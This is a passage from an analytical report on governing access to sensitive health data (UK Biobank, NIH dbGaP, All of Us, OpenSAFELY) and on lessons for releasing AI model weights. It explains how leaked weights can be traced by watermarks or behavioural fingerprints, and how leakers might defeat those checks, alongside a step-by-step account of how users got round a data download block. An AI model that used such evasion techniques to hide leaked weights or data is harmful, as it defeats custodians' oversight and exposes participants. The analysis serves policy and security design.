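UK Biobank's experience suggests that NIH's rate is too low. Based on legal notices to GitHub, a roughly estimated 0.4 to 4 per cent of UK Biobank's projects exposed records there. NIH's rate is a share of requests, not projects, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But GitHub is public and searchable, and Rocher could count the notices without UK Biobank's help. The dbGaP list includes only one user who posted records on a public website. Either dbGaP's users were much more careful than UK Biobank's, or NIH wasn't finding the files they posted.

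NIH could use random audits to estimate the violation rate instead of guessing it. If it thoroughly inspected 300 randomly chosen projects and found no violations, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. Three hundred inspections would be expensive, but far cheaper than inspecting everyone, and the prospect of a visit might also make other users more careful. The estimate would cover only violations that inspectors can find, so it would largely miss deliberately hidden copies.

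### Declarations, publications and searches at UK Biobank

Each institution must verify in its annual report to UK Biobank that everyone with access is registered, and attest that it is keeping to the agreement. An institution that doesn't comply loses access. UK Biobank calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, but institutions make them only once a year.

A declaration can reveal that an institution has forgotten to register someone, and it makes a later denial harder, but it doesn't help if the institution lies or doesn't know what its staff are doing. The hospitals in the April 2026 sale cases blamed a postgraduate and a temporary employee who had used colleagues' accounts. If that is true, the hospitals could have signed their declarations honestly.

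Staff compare published papers and patents with the approved project and ask the institution to explain any mismatch. This check relies less on trust, because a paper shows what the researchers did. It is best at catching researchers who drift from their original plan and then publish openly. Someone who sells the records, or uses them to set insurance prices, has no reason to write a paper. The check also comes late, because the research is finished by the time a paper appears.

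UK Biobank also pays a contractor to search the internet and the dark web for leaks, and the company that runs its platform sends it alerts about suspicious activity, including unusual downloads. None of these controls detected the sale listings, and the independent expert who reviewed the incident thought UK Biobank might never have known of them without the anonymous tip. The expert also said it is hard to build a system that reliably detects this kind of exposure.

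The platform sends alerts only after a download, so they can't prevent it. UK Biobank's committee has recommended a dedicated security team to look for misuse and exposed records. It has also recommended audits to check whether finished projects have deleted their data, with more attention to the riskier ones. The agreement already allowed such audits.

### Site visits in the NHS

England's National Health Service has sent auditors to organisations that receive patient data. The audits followed a 2014 review in which Nick Partridge, a director of the Health and Social Care Information Centre, examined how the centre's predecessor had released data. He found lapses in the controls and recommended that the centre audit how recipients use, store and delete the data. The centre later became NHS Digital, whose auditors compared recipients' practices with their agreements and published reports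 on their findings.

An on-site auditor can check much of what GAO said NIH was not checking, including whether a disk is encrypted, who can open a folder, and whether anyone can produce a record of deletion. Auditors can also find problems that the organisation didn't know about and so could not have declared.

Visits are much less useful against someone who is hiding a copy. An auditor sees the server that the institution shows them, not a memory stick at an employee's home, and an announced visit gives people time to remove evidence. If the custodian mainly chooses to visit recipients it already suspects, auditors will find more problems per visit, but the proportion with problems won't be a fair estimate for the other recipients.

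### NIH's new standards

In September 2025, five months after GAO's findings, NIH (2025) issued security and operating standards for its controlled-access repositories. They took effect in stages, ending on 25 February 2026. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) covers logging, proving users' identities and reviewing whether repositories follow NIH's security practices. At each stage, the NIH official responsible for a repository had to sign a statement that the repository met the requirements, and the repository had to send evidence to a security officer.

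GAO now lists its recommendation on monitoring as implemented. It says NIH plans to use the logs as an audit trail to monitor compliance and investigate incidents, and that NIH's new procedures should help identify suspicious users.

Logs make it easier to detect some problems, such as one account downloading an unusual number of datasets or someone logging in from an unexpected country. But once a user has downloaded the data, the repository's log can't show what happens on the university's server. For that, NIH says it still relies on all users to attest that their institution complies with NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, or with a comparable international standard if they work abroad and can't meet the US one.

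GAO's criticism was partly about encryption and locked server rooms at users' institutions, but its explanation for closing the recommendation doesn't mention inspections at those institutions. Even with the recommendation closed, NIH could still miss the kind of violation that prompted it.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight should be proportionate to the risk and continue for as long as people use the data. They add that audit logs need to be tied to institutional accountability for what later happens to the data. This condition is sensible because a log detects very little if nobody reads it or if nobody questions the institution about what it shows.

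### The December 2025 proposal

NIH cited GAO's recommendation again in December 2025, when it proposed a single policy on controlled access for all the human research it supports. The draft lists 11 kinds of data that researchers would have to protect, including genomic data, personal health data, precise locations and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. They would not have to restrict access to data they had already shared.

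The proposal would increase the amount of restricted-access data more than it would increase monitoring. Repositories that follow NIH's September 2025 standards would automatically comply. Others would have to meet the draft's minimum standards, which do not include audits of approved users. A repository could therefore satisfy the policy without checking what users did with the data they downloaded.

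The public could comment until 18 March 2026, and NIH has since published the responses in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In late November, NIH had yet to take further action on the draft, according to *Immediate*, a Harvard Medical School page that tracks changes in research rules.

### Tracing a copy to a project

Tracing starts after a copy turns up where it shouldn't be. UK Biobank can trace a copy because it gives each project different participant codes.

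When a leaked table appears, analysts look up its codes in UK Biobank's records to find the project that received them. A few rows may be enough. In the April investigation, analysts traced two listings from screenshots.

The codes identify only the project, which can include several institutions and dozens of researchers, so the custodian still has to ask the project's leader who had access. The codes also don't show how the data got out, because the leaked file would contain the same codes whether someone stole a laptop or deliberately sold the data.

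Someone who knows about the codes can also delete the column containing them or replace them with new numbers. The health records might still match UK Biobank's originals, but several projects may have received the same records. In the MUMDATA case, UK Biobank could not conclusively link a sample dataset to any project, and it has not said why. The method works best against careless people and sellers who don't expect anyone to investigate.

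### Marking each recipient's weights

Model weights contain no participant codes that a developer could change, so the developer has to add a mark. Google DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each applicant's AlphaFold 3 files. If an identifier is stored beside the weights, such as in a file's header, anyone can remove it by saving the weights to a new file. A mark that is harder to remove has to be in the weights themselves.

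One way to trace a leaked copy is to give each recipient a model with a different secret pattern of small changes to its weights. The developer picks *N* weights and, for each recipient, moves each one up or down with equal probability by a tiny amount *e*. The model behaves almost exactly as before. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights and checks whether the differences correlate with any recipient's pattern.

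The check can still work after someone trains the model further. If that training shifted each weight by a random amount of typical size *s*, the right recipient's pattern would score about *e*√*N*/*s*, where *e* is the size of the marking changes and *N* is the number of marked weights. With a million marked weights and marking changes a tenth as large as those from training, the score would be about 100. A wrong recipient's pattern would usually score between −2 and 2, so the developer could be very confident of the match.

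Recipients could work together to hide the source. If ten of them averaged their copies, each pattern would become ten times weaker, and the factor would fall from 100 to 10, which is still high enough to identify all ten. If a hundred did so, the factor would fall to 1, which the developer couldn't distinguish from chance. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the later changes are unrelated to the patterns.

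A determined leaker can also add random noise to the weights, or round them to fewer digits, which many people do anyway to run a model on cheaper hardware. They can reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, so the developer has to undo the reordering before comparing the weights. A new model trained to imitate the leaked one's answers would not contain the pattern at all, although training it takes more work and may produce a weaker model.

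Comparing weights also requires the leaked file. If someone runs the model privately and offers it through a website, the developer sees only its answers. Researchers have therefore developed behavioural fingerprints. The developer trains each copy to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then sends the prompts to the suspicious website and sees which reply comes back. These fingerprints can survive a fair amount of further training, but researchers have shown that attackers who understand the method can often suppress them, for example by filtering out odd replies. The developer also can't use this test on a model that outsiders can't query.

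Fingerprints are still worth adding to weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants. They cost little compared with training the model, and most careless users won't try to remove them. They would also show whose copy had leaked, which Meta's statement after the LLaMA leak left unclear. But a developer who keeps the list of patterns can also produce any recipient's marked copy, so an accused recipient could reasonably ask whether the developer's own staff leaked the weights. An independent record of each download would help settle that.

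## Penalties, deletion and recall

When a gatekeeper learns that a user has broken the rules, it can suspend the user, ban the user's institution or demand that people delete their copies. These measures work best on researchers who want access again and poorly on someone who already has the weights and never signed an agreement.

### Whom a use agreement binds

NIH's use agreement for dbGaP binds the institution and the principal investigator, who leads the project. Students, employees and contractors who work under the investigator also become approved users, but the investigator and the institution must make sure they follow the terms.

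NIH's main power under the agreement is to suspend or revoke access to all of its controlled genomic data. It can also take "further compliance measures" against an institution that repeatedly breaks the terms or ignores its requests, but the terms don't specify those measures and set no fine or fixed sum in damages. After the project ends, an institution that keeps a minimal copy of the data to support its published results must continue to protect it, and needs new approval to use it for any other research.

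Someone who gets the data from an approved user has made no promise to NIH, but NIH can still ask them to destroy it. NIH confirmed that the three unapproved people who had downloaded dbGaP records from a sharing site destroyed them, and a journal and its peer reviewers destroyed their copies on request. These people had little reason to refuse. John Fuerst, Bryan Pesta's collaborator, refused to destroy his data, and NIH counted this as a further violation by Pesta because, as principal investigator, he was responsible for Fuerst's compliance.

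Criminal law can apply to people who aren't bound by the contract. Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. UK Biobank says the data protection regulator's enquiry into the sale listings concerns this offence. The maximum penalty is a fine, and the regulator would first have to identify the sellers, who are presumably in China.

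### Suspensions at dbGaP

NIH suspended the user in 14 of the 18 dbGaP cases through July 2018 that were caused mainly by users or their institutions. The table shows how long each suspension lasted and what the user had done.

| Suspension | Cases | What the users had done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Changed institution without reapplying; gave data to a journal; had a trainee who submitted an abstract too early; found a security weakness at their own institution |
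| One month | 1 | Emailed unencrypted data to other approved users |
| Two months | 1 | Put data on a cloud service when the rules didn't allow it |
| Three months | 6 | Five did research outside their approved request; one posted information about participants on a public website |
| Six months | 6 | Three published or presented results before an embargo ended; two did research that also broke the dataset's own limits on use; one put data on the sharing site |

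Suspensions lasted about four months on average, and users could apply again afterwards. A suspension might therefore delay a user's paper, but it was unlikely to end their career.

The penalties don't closely follow the risk to participants. A user who published before the embargo ended lost access for six months, while the one who posted participants' information on a public website lost it for three. The embargo reasonably protects the original study team's chance to publish first, but it is hard to see why breaking it should bring a longer suspension than exposing records, unless the information on the website was trivial.

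NIH also doesn't seem to have given shorter suspensions to people who reported themselves. One user told NIH about doing unapproved research and got three months, the same as four others who had gone beyond their requests. The user who had put data on the sharing site reported it within 24 hours and got six months, the longest suspension on the list. Some of the others may have reported themselves too, since NIH doesn't explain how most cases were discovered. But NIH depends heavily on self-reporting, and the list gives users little encouragement to do it. NIH would lose almost nothing by promising shorter suspensions for prompt reports.

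Pesta's three-year ban in May 2021 was much more severe, and it also stopped him from working with the data under anyone else's approval. White reports that Laura Bloomberg, the university's provost, described it as the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a principal investigator. No penalty on NIH's own list exceeds six months, which is consistent with her description at least up to July 2018.

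Losing his job was probably worse for Pesta than the ban. Cleveland State first reprimanded him, then set up a committee that found research misconduct, and dismissed him in February 2022. NIH's findings can lead an employer to dismiss a professor, which NIH has no power to do itself.

### Whom the penalties deter

A four-month suspension is a weak deterrent if users don't expect NIH to catch them. If NIH detected one violation in ten and imposed the average suspension each time, a rule-breaker would lose about 12 days of access in expectation, which many people would accept for a publishable result. A one-in-ten chance of losing a permanent job is much more frightening, so career researchers have good reason to fear a serious finding, even if a routine suspension doesn't worry them much.

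Outsiders have less to lose from penalties. NIH refused Fuerst permission to publish a paper based on the dbGaP data in February 2020 and didn't approve his later requests, but he published it that September anyway. Pesta said that NIH hadn't answered Fuerst's follow-up questions and that Fuerst took the silence as permission. Fuerst also declined to speak to the university's committee. NIH had never approved him as an applicant in his own right, so it had no approval to take away, and he had no job at Cleveland State to lose.

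UK Biobank had the same problem when two Chinese hospitals blamed the sale listings on an unregistered postgraduate and a temporary employee. It could penalise only the people and institutions that had given them access. Those penalties may still help, because a lead researcher who could lose a whole project has a reason to stop colleagues from sharing logins.

### Bans on whole institutions

UK Biobank went further than NIH usually does and banned whole hospitals. It banned Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and Beijing Chao-Yang's partner hospital. It told Second Xiangya to close all its approved projects and delete the data, and it began closing the projects at Tongji. However, its June report doesn't list Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, the source of the second seller's dataset, among those banned.

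Banning an institution gives its managers a reason to supervise everyone who uses the data. It also punishes researchers who had no part in the breach, and it can be unclear who belongs to the banned institution. Second Xiangya Hospital is part of Central South University, which has approved projects of its own. UK Biobank planned to ask the university for an assurance that the hospital would do what it was told, but did not announce a ban on the university.

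UK Biobank needs a banned hospital's help to find and delete old copies, and a permanent ban also gives the hospital less reason to help because it has no prospect of regaining access. Second Xiangya's lead researcher confirmed that the project had deleted its data, but a long suspension that ends only after an inspection would give a hospital more reason to cooperate.

UK Biobank's committee recommended reviewing whether to use "more extensive sanctions" on researchers, and Caixin reported in November that tougher punishment was planned. Collins has already warned researchers that posting participants' data with their code is a material breach of contract and that "sanctions will be applied". The warning is firmer than UK Biobank's 2022 notice but doesn't specify the sanctions. A published scale, like the one readers can infer from NIH's cases, would give researchers a better idea of the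 penalties they could face for carelessness.

### What a confirmation of deletion proves

Gatekeepers usually ask for deletion because they or a study made a mistake, rather than because a user misbehaved. NIH reports that someone destroyed a copy of the data in 23 of the 38 dbGaP cases. The largest recall involved the 64 approved users who had downloaded the records of 77 people who had not consented. Another involved 49 users, after a study submitted the records of someone who had withdrawn.

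NIH typically writes that it "requested, and confirmed" the destruction. It doesn't explain how it confirmed this, but presumably the users told it so. None of the 23 descriptions mentions a refusal. The descriptions are good evidence that approved users answer NIH's messages and some evidence that they delete the files, but they don't prove that every copy is gone.

Deletion would be very hard to prove. An institution can produce a log of a file being erased from one server, but no log can prove that there isn't another copy on a laptop or in an old backup. Honest users can also forget copies they made. If each of the 64 users had a 98 per cent chance of finding and deleting every copy, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.98<sup>64</sup>, or about 27 per cent.

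NIH also can recall data only from people it can find. In another case, it discovered that microbe samples in an open database still contained traces of human DNA, from which someone could work out human genetic sequences. NIH confirmed that 35 approved users had destroyed their copies, but anyone can download from an open database without approval, so others may have kept theirs.

In the Pesta case, even a long investigation didn't establish where the data were. NIH ordered the university to make sure that both Pesta and the operators of the Dutch server destroyed what they had. The university's committee later complained of a "lack of clarity" about where the data "were - or may still be - stored", according to White.

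### UK Biobank's missing confirmations

UK Biobank is trying to recall data on a much larger scale. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion despite reminders. They make up nearly half of all the institutions that UK Biobank had allowed to download data before mid-2024. In April, about 1,200 unfinished projects were still allowed to keep their downloads.

An institution that didn't confirm deletion may still have deleted the data. Its lead researcher may have retired, or the reminder may have gone to an address that nobody reads. But if only one in twenty of the 700 still had a copy, 35 institutions would have data they had no right to keep, and UK Biobank could not tell which ones.

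Old copies also make it harder for participants to withdraw. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they wanted to leave the study after the breach, and most chose the option that forbids any further use of their data. UK Biobank can remove their records from its own platform, but someone at each institution has to remove them from downloaded copies.

UK Biobank's committee called for old downloads to be removed "as far as possible". Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, described the plan as an attempt to recall data from legitimate researchers. The contract already allowed audits, so UK Biobank needed staff and determination more than new powers.

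The main incentive to comply is access to the reopened platform. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, this access depends on the compliance of the whole institution as well as the project. Collins adds that UK Biobank will ask a lead at each institution to coordinate the confirmations for every finished project. One forgotten dataset could therefore keep a whole university off the platform. This incentive should work well at a university with dozens of active projects, where many people will press the person responsible to sign. It won't motivate a company that finished its only project in 2019 and doesn't want to use the platform again.

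UK Biobank has also stopped taking requests for new exemptions from the download ban, according to its *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026). Collins extended all projects by six months to make up for the closure, and this may slow the recall. If the extension covers projects that use downloaded data, the last of them could keep their copies until October 2027 instead of April.

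UK Biobank doesn't seem to have published a newer count of missing confirmations. The number should fall as researchers return, but it is easy to sign a confirmation when that is all a researcher has to do to use the platform. The audits will matter more than the signatures, and UK Biobank should publish their results.

### Licences for model weights

A developer can put similar terms in a licence for model weights, including a ban on sharing and a duty to delete. For example, Google DeepMind bars approved users of AlphaFold 3 from publishing the weights. But suspension is a much weaker penalty for weights than for data. A dbGaP user must renew NIH's approval every year and may want other datasets. A suspended user who has already downloaded a model can still run it, and loses only later versions and the developer's goodwill.

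The developer can sue an approved user for breaking the contract. To act against anyone else who has a copy, it needs a right that applies to people who never signed. Copyright is the obvious candidate, but whether it covers weights is doubtful. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work doesn't earn copyright without some creativity. American courts also require a human author. People write a model's code and choose its training data, but an automatic process sets the value of each weight.

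A developer could reply that copyright protects the machine-readable version of a computer program, which is also a long string of numbers that a machine produces. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights for training to translate. Whether copyright protects weights may also vary by country, since British law has long had a special rule for works that a computer generates without a human author.

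Trade secret law may fit gated weights better. It protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and it can apply to someone who knew, or should have known, that a copy was leaked in breach of a promise of confidentiality. Vetting applicants and requiring confidentiality would help a developer show that it took such steps. A developer that lets anyone click "I Accept" and pass the model on would struggle to claim that the weights are secret. The protection is also lost once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, because they are no longer secret.

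No court seems to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights, or to have enforced a weights licence against someone who leaked them. The nearest precedents concern software. In 2021, the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, sued the German company ChessBase for selling products based on their code without following its licence. In a 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed to stop distributing Stockfish for a year. The developers could enforce the licence because ChessBase was a known company with products to sell. If someone posted a model's weights anonymously, the developer would not know whom to sue, and there would be no sales to stop.

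A licence is harder to enforce abroad, even when the developer knows who broke it. A developer that wins in an English court, for example, has to ask a Chinese court to recognise the judgment before it takes effect in China. The licence could require arbitration instead, because most countries have agreed by treaty to enforce arbitrators' awards. Arbitration would help against a foreign university that signed the licence, but not against a stranger who got the weights from one of its students.

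### Takedown requests

Takedown requests avoid most of these legal questions. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a website from liability for what its user posted if it promptly removes the file after a valid complaint. It is therefore safer for the website to remove the file, and it doesn't have to work out whether the copyright claim is right. Meta got 403 repositories removed from GitHub this way after the LLaMA leak, without any court deciding whether it owned copyright in the weights.

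If the person who posted the file objects, the website may restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A developer that sued would be asking a judge to rule on whether copyright protects weights at all, and a loss would weaken every later complaint. The developer may therefore choose not to sue, so a poster who is willing to give a name and risk a lawsuit may get the file restored.

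UK Biobank also got the Xianyu listings removed, mainly through persuasion. It wrote to the hospitals and to Alibaba, and hired a Chinese law firm to watch for listings that stayed up. On 20 April it asked the British government for help. By the next morning, a week after the anonymous tip, the listings it had reported to the government seemed to be gone. New ones appeared, and Alibaba removed those too and set up automatic keyword searches to catch more. Few AI developers could count on such help from two governments, although a dangerous enough model might get the same attention.

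Removing a listing makes the data harder to buy, but the seller still has the file, and the same is true of weights. Carter and Butchello warn that once a developer has shared a complete model openly, some version of it will probably always be available. A developer can send complaints to GitHub or Hugging Face, which each have an address and a business to protect, but there is no comparable company to contact about a BitTorrent download.

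## Download compared with work on the host's own system

If a custodian never hands out copies, it has none to recall. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in June 2026 called ending downloads of participants' records "the most important change" in UK Biobank's plans. But keeping data on the host's system does little against deliberate leaks unless the host also controls what users take away. UK Biobank believes that the records offered for sale in April came from its hosted platform.

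### How UK Biobank moved to a platform

UK Biobank built its platform because its data had become too large to send out. In 2019 public funders, the medical charity Wellcome and four companies agreed to pay for sequencing the whole genomes of all 500,000 participants. The results would fill petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so Wellcome gave £20 million for a system on which researchers could analyse them. The four companies began using it in late 2020, and it opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. In *Innovative Cloud-Based Research Analysis Platform Launched to Increase Scale and Accessibility* (2021), UK Biobank promised secure access "from anywhere in the world".

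For almost three years, researchers could either use the platform or download the data, except for the genome sequences. They could also download other data from the platform itself. UK Biobank says that at that stage it aimed to let in only approved researchers, not to stop them from taking data out.

In May 2024, UK Biobank decided to require new projects to use the platform, and it told researchers in July. By the end of August it had blocked downloads of its own data files in thousands of existing workspaces, the online folders where project teams keep their data and results. The table shows what most researchers could download at each stage, and what UK Biobank plans to allow after it reopens the platform.

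| Stage | Where researchers work | What they can take away |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to September 2021 | Their own computers | The data supplied to their project |
| September 2021 to mid-2024 | Their own computers or the platform | Everything except whole genome sequences |
| August 2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exemptions | Any file they have created, unchecked |
| First stage of reopening | The platform | Nothing |
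| Later stage, with manual checks | The platform | A limited number of checked files |
| Planned for 2027, with automated checks | The platform | All results that pass |

### Why the download block failed

UK Biobank marked each file it supplied as non-downloadable. The mark applied to the file, but not to the information in it, so a user could get around it in a few steps:

1. The user opens a protected table in an analysis program on the platform, as any researcher has to do.
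2. The program reads the participants' records into its memory.
3. The user changes the table slightly, for example by removing a column, and saves it under a new name.
4. The platform treats the new file as the user's own work, so it doesn't add the mark.
5. The user downloads the file as a research result.

UK Biobank couldn't extend the mark to every file made from participants' data, because that would have included every graph and average and left researchers with nothing to publish. A person or a program has to inspect each new file to decide whether it contains results or participants' records, and UK Biobank had no such check.

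medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) pointed out this weakness in March 2026, a month before the anonymous tip about the sale listings. It described the platform as "seemingly without output checking" and said that nobody had independently assessed it. In 2025, UK Biobank had also agreed with NHS England and the government not to put GP records on the platform until it had such checking. Hospital diagnoses were already there, and it is hard to see why they needed less protection.

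The missing check also made accidental leaks possible. A researcher could create a notebook on the platform, download it with rows of participants' records still in it, and post it with the code for a paper. Hosting made this less likely than when researchers kept whole datasets on their laptops, but it didn't rule it out.

### What an output check can catch

In a manual check, a trained person opens each file before it leaves the host's system and looks for anything that describes an individual. A table with one row per participant is easy to recognise. Small counts are harder to catch, because a table showing that one person in a village has a rare disease may identify that person. UK Biobank already advises researchers to round or suppress very small numbers in their publications.

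Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. Suppose one table shows that 12 patients at a clinic have a disease, and another shows that 11 of them are under 90. Anyone with both tables can subtract to learn that exactly one patient with the disease is 90 or older. A reviewer who sees the tables months apart could easily approve both.

UK Biobank estimates that manual checking would require more than 80 full-time employees because it has so many users. If each employee cost £50,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, 80 would cost £4 million a year. That is a lot for a charity, but only about £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed about the suspension. Recruiting and training 80 people might be harder than paying them.

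UK Biobank is therefore buying an automated system in two parts. One holds each file before it can leave, and the other, a "decision engine", uses AI to inspect the file so that people have fewer to review. Software can apply the same rules to every file and compare it with the original records, which no human reviewer could do by eye.

Neither method is reliable against someone who hides data well. A yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 500,000 participants takes up 500,000 bits, or 62.5 kilobytes, which is smaller than the files for many graphs. A skilled user could spread those bits through the last digits of a long table of statistics. UK Biobank's new security measures include a limit on the size of exported files, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*. Such a limit would stop someone from exporting the whole collection at once, but they could still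 export one sensitive fact about every participant.

A user can also photograph the screen, which an output check can't detect. UK Biobank's committee says that once a check is in place, an incident like the one in April "should no longer be possible". This is reasonable if it means saving an altered table and downloading it, as the sellers seem to have done, but too confident if it also covers more careful sellers.

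Trained AI models are an especially difficult output to check, because a reviewer can't tell from reading the weights whether a model has memorised patients' records. The PHG Foundation argues that Britain's planned Health Data Research Service needs a credible way to audit such models, and that saying the work happened in a secure setting isn't enough. Until a good test exists, the cautious choice is to keep the model in the secure setting with the data.

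### Has the platform reopened?

As of early December 2026, more than seven months after closing the platform, UK Biobank doesn't seem to have announced that researchers can use it again. It has postponed the reopening repeatedly. On 23 April it told researchers to expect access again in "the first part of May". According to the June committee report, the platform would stay closed until an output check was ready. UK Biobank then planned to reopen it in stages from September, with no downloads at first.

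Reopening without downloads is at least as safe as waiting for a check, and it lets researchers resume their analyses even if they can't take the results away. But before UK Biobank can reopen this way, it needs assurance from outside security experts and approval from the public bodies that supply health records, according to its answers to researchers. The assurance came in October, but the approvals were still missing in mid-November, Caixin reported.

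UK Biobank is also adding controls on what users can bring in from untrusted sources. It hasn't explained why, but a user could upload a program that disguises participants' records as results, or a second dataset that helps re-identify participants.

The manual check was due in late 2026, with what Collins called "only limited capacity". Collins aims to have the automated check ready in early 2027, and the main text of the committee's report gives the same target, but the report's detailed schedule has the decision engine finished between April and June 2027. Researchers would be wise to plan for the later date, given what happened to the earlier ones.

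The government has also been tightening its expectations. On the day the platform closed, a minister told the House of Commons that guidance on controlling data from research studies would follow soon, according to Hansard's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) on 2 July. UK Biobank plans to have the platform ready for NHS England to assess as a secure environment by the end of 2027, more than six years after the platform opened to researchers.

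### Systems that checked outputs from the start

A host can restrict access further, as OpenSAFELY does. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built it in 2020 to study COVID-19 using the GP records of most people in England. Users write their code on made-up data with the same structure as the real records. The system then runs the code on the real records, which users never browse. Trained staff check the resulting tables and graphs before releasing them, and the public can see what code each project ran.

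Someone who borrowed a colleague's OpenSAFELY login would have no table of patients to save. They could write code that tried to print one, but the attempt would leave a public record, and a checker would have to approve the output. But researchers can't explore the records freely either, so OpenSAFELY suits studies that count diagnoses and prescriptions much better than studies that examine thousands of brain scans for something unexpected.

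Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes of NHS patients, lets approved researchers see individual records on its system, but anything they want to take out has to go through an airlock, where staff review it. The company was one of the organisations that advised UK Biobank on the design of its automated check.

No leak of patients' records seems to have been reported from either system. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because both have had far fewer users than UK Biobank. A system that had hosted 200 projects without a leak could still have a true leak rate as high as 1.5 per cent of projects, at the 95 per cent confidence level. By comparison, the sale listings involved only about 0.1 per cent of UK Biobank's projects. The case for output checks therefore depends more on how they work than on their record so far.

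### The tick box at All of Us

The All of Us programme also lets researchers analyse participants' records on a hosted system, and its policies forbid downloading detailed data about individuals. Auditors from the Office of Inspector General at HHS, NIH's parent department, examined how well the organisation running the system for NIH enforced such rules (*The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, 2025).

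The NIH database hardly enforced its ban on downloading detailed data. According to FedScoop's *NIH database needs cybersecurity improvements, watchdog finds*, users who tried to download the data saw a warning that this was prohibited. They could still go ahead if they ticked a box stating that they understood the policies and would follow them when using the download.

A warning like this may stop a researcher who has clicked the wrong button, and ticking the box makes it harder to claim ignorance later. It does not stop someone who intends to take the data. The wording was also odd, since users had to promise that a prohibited download would follow the policies that prohibited it.

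The auditors also found that the system didn't stop users from logging in while abroad and that the operator was too slow to fix known security problems. NIH hadn't told the operator that genomic data raise national security concerns, so the operator rated its systems as moderate risk when it should have rated them as high risk. However, the operator had added some protections beyond those required for moderate risk.

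NIH accepted all five recommendations, and the HHS Office of Inspector General now lists them as implemented. The office closed four on 1 April 2026. These covered access from abroad, sharing the security concerns, reconsidering the risk rating and fixing weaknesses on time. It closed the fifth, on downloads, on 17 April.

The fifth recommendation called for a control "or compensating control" to prevent downloads. It isn't clear from the public summary which NIH's operator chose. A technical block on downloading the original files would be better than a tick box, but UK Biobank had such a block too. The useful test would be whether a user can save a slightly altered table and take it out, and NIH could reassure participants by publishing the result.

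### What a suspension costs

A custodian that hosts the work can cut off access, but doing so harms everyone on the platform. On 23 April, UK Biobank cut off all its users and stopped analyses that were running. Researchers wrote to say that they might miss thesis deadlines, conferences and grant milestones. UK Biobank paid for their data storage and the interrupted computing, and gave every project a six-month extension, but the closure has now lasted longer than that.

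UK Biobank received only 97 support requests about the incident by 7 May, compared with 1,182 about other matters. The count is a poor measure of the harm, because researchers who had just received an email explaining the closure had little to ask. The suspension also delays research that hasn't started. UK Biobank has stopped adding data to the platform and expects the next release in the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

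Projects with old downloads could presumably carry on, so the suspension least affected the researchers using the arrangement UK Biobank considered riskier. Some will remember this the next time a custodian asks them to delete a copy. A host that wants people to give up downloads therefore has to keep its own system available.

### What tighter rules for downloads cost

NIH still allows downloads of many of its datasets but, since January 2025, has required the computers that receive them to meet NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent standard. The widely used second revision of that standard lists 110 requirements, on matters such as encryption, logging and who can enter the server room. A large university may already have suitable servers because of defence contracts, but a smaller one may have to build or rent them.

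Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that Andrew Lynn, who studies brain development at the University of Louisville, wanted data from the ABCD Study. The university had no compliant servers for the project, and the group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround. Lynn's research has slowed, which is worrying for someone who doesn't yet have a permanent post.

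Lynn had planned to use brain scans and questionnaires, not genetic data. Such projects aren't exempt, because NIH has extended the rule to all its controlled-access data, according to ABCD Study's *Data Sharing*. The broader rule is defensible, since brain scans and children's answers to personal questions can be sensitive too, but it means a researcher can't avoid the expense by leaving out genetic data.

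The ABCD Study will let researchers whose institutions don't plan to meet the standard analyse the data inside the study's own system. But a security review delayed this option from spring to autumn 2026, while the requirement was already in force. NIH could have spared people like Lynn most of the disruption by opening hosted access before it closed the other route.

The standard mainly protects against intruders, such as those behind the compromised servers on GAO's list. It wouldn't have stopped Bryan Pesta or the person who misled NIH to get ABCD data, since both could have done the same work on perfectly secure computers. Hosting keeps records on the host's system but can't limit users to approved questions. An output check wouldn't have stopped Pesta's paper either, because its results were statistics.

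### Three ways to host a model

A developer can host a model at several levels of access. The table compares three of them with a download.

| Access | What it allows | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Testing answers, probing safeguards, building products | Seeing or changing the weights; repeating a study after the host retires the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus adapting the model with the user's own examples | Studying the model's internal workings; trying new training methods |
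| Weights in protected infrastructure | Examining internal activity, altering a temporary copy, running the user's own code | Taking the weights away; working without the host's approval |
| Download | All of the above | Nothing, except by contract |

A query interface is enough for much research. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives bad medical advice needs only its answers. But studying why it gives that advice usually requires access to its internal activity, and independent researchers can't confirm a result if the developer has since changed the model. Scientists complained of similar limits when DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website.

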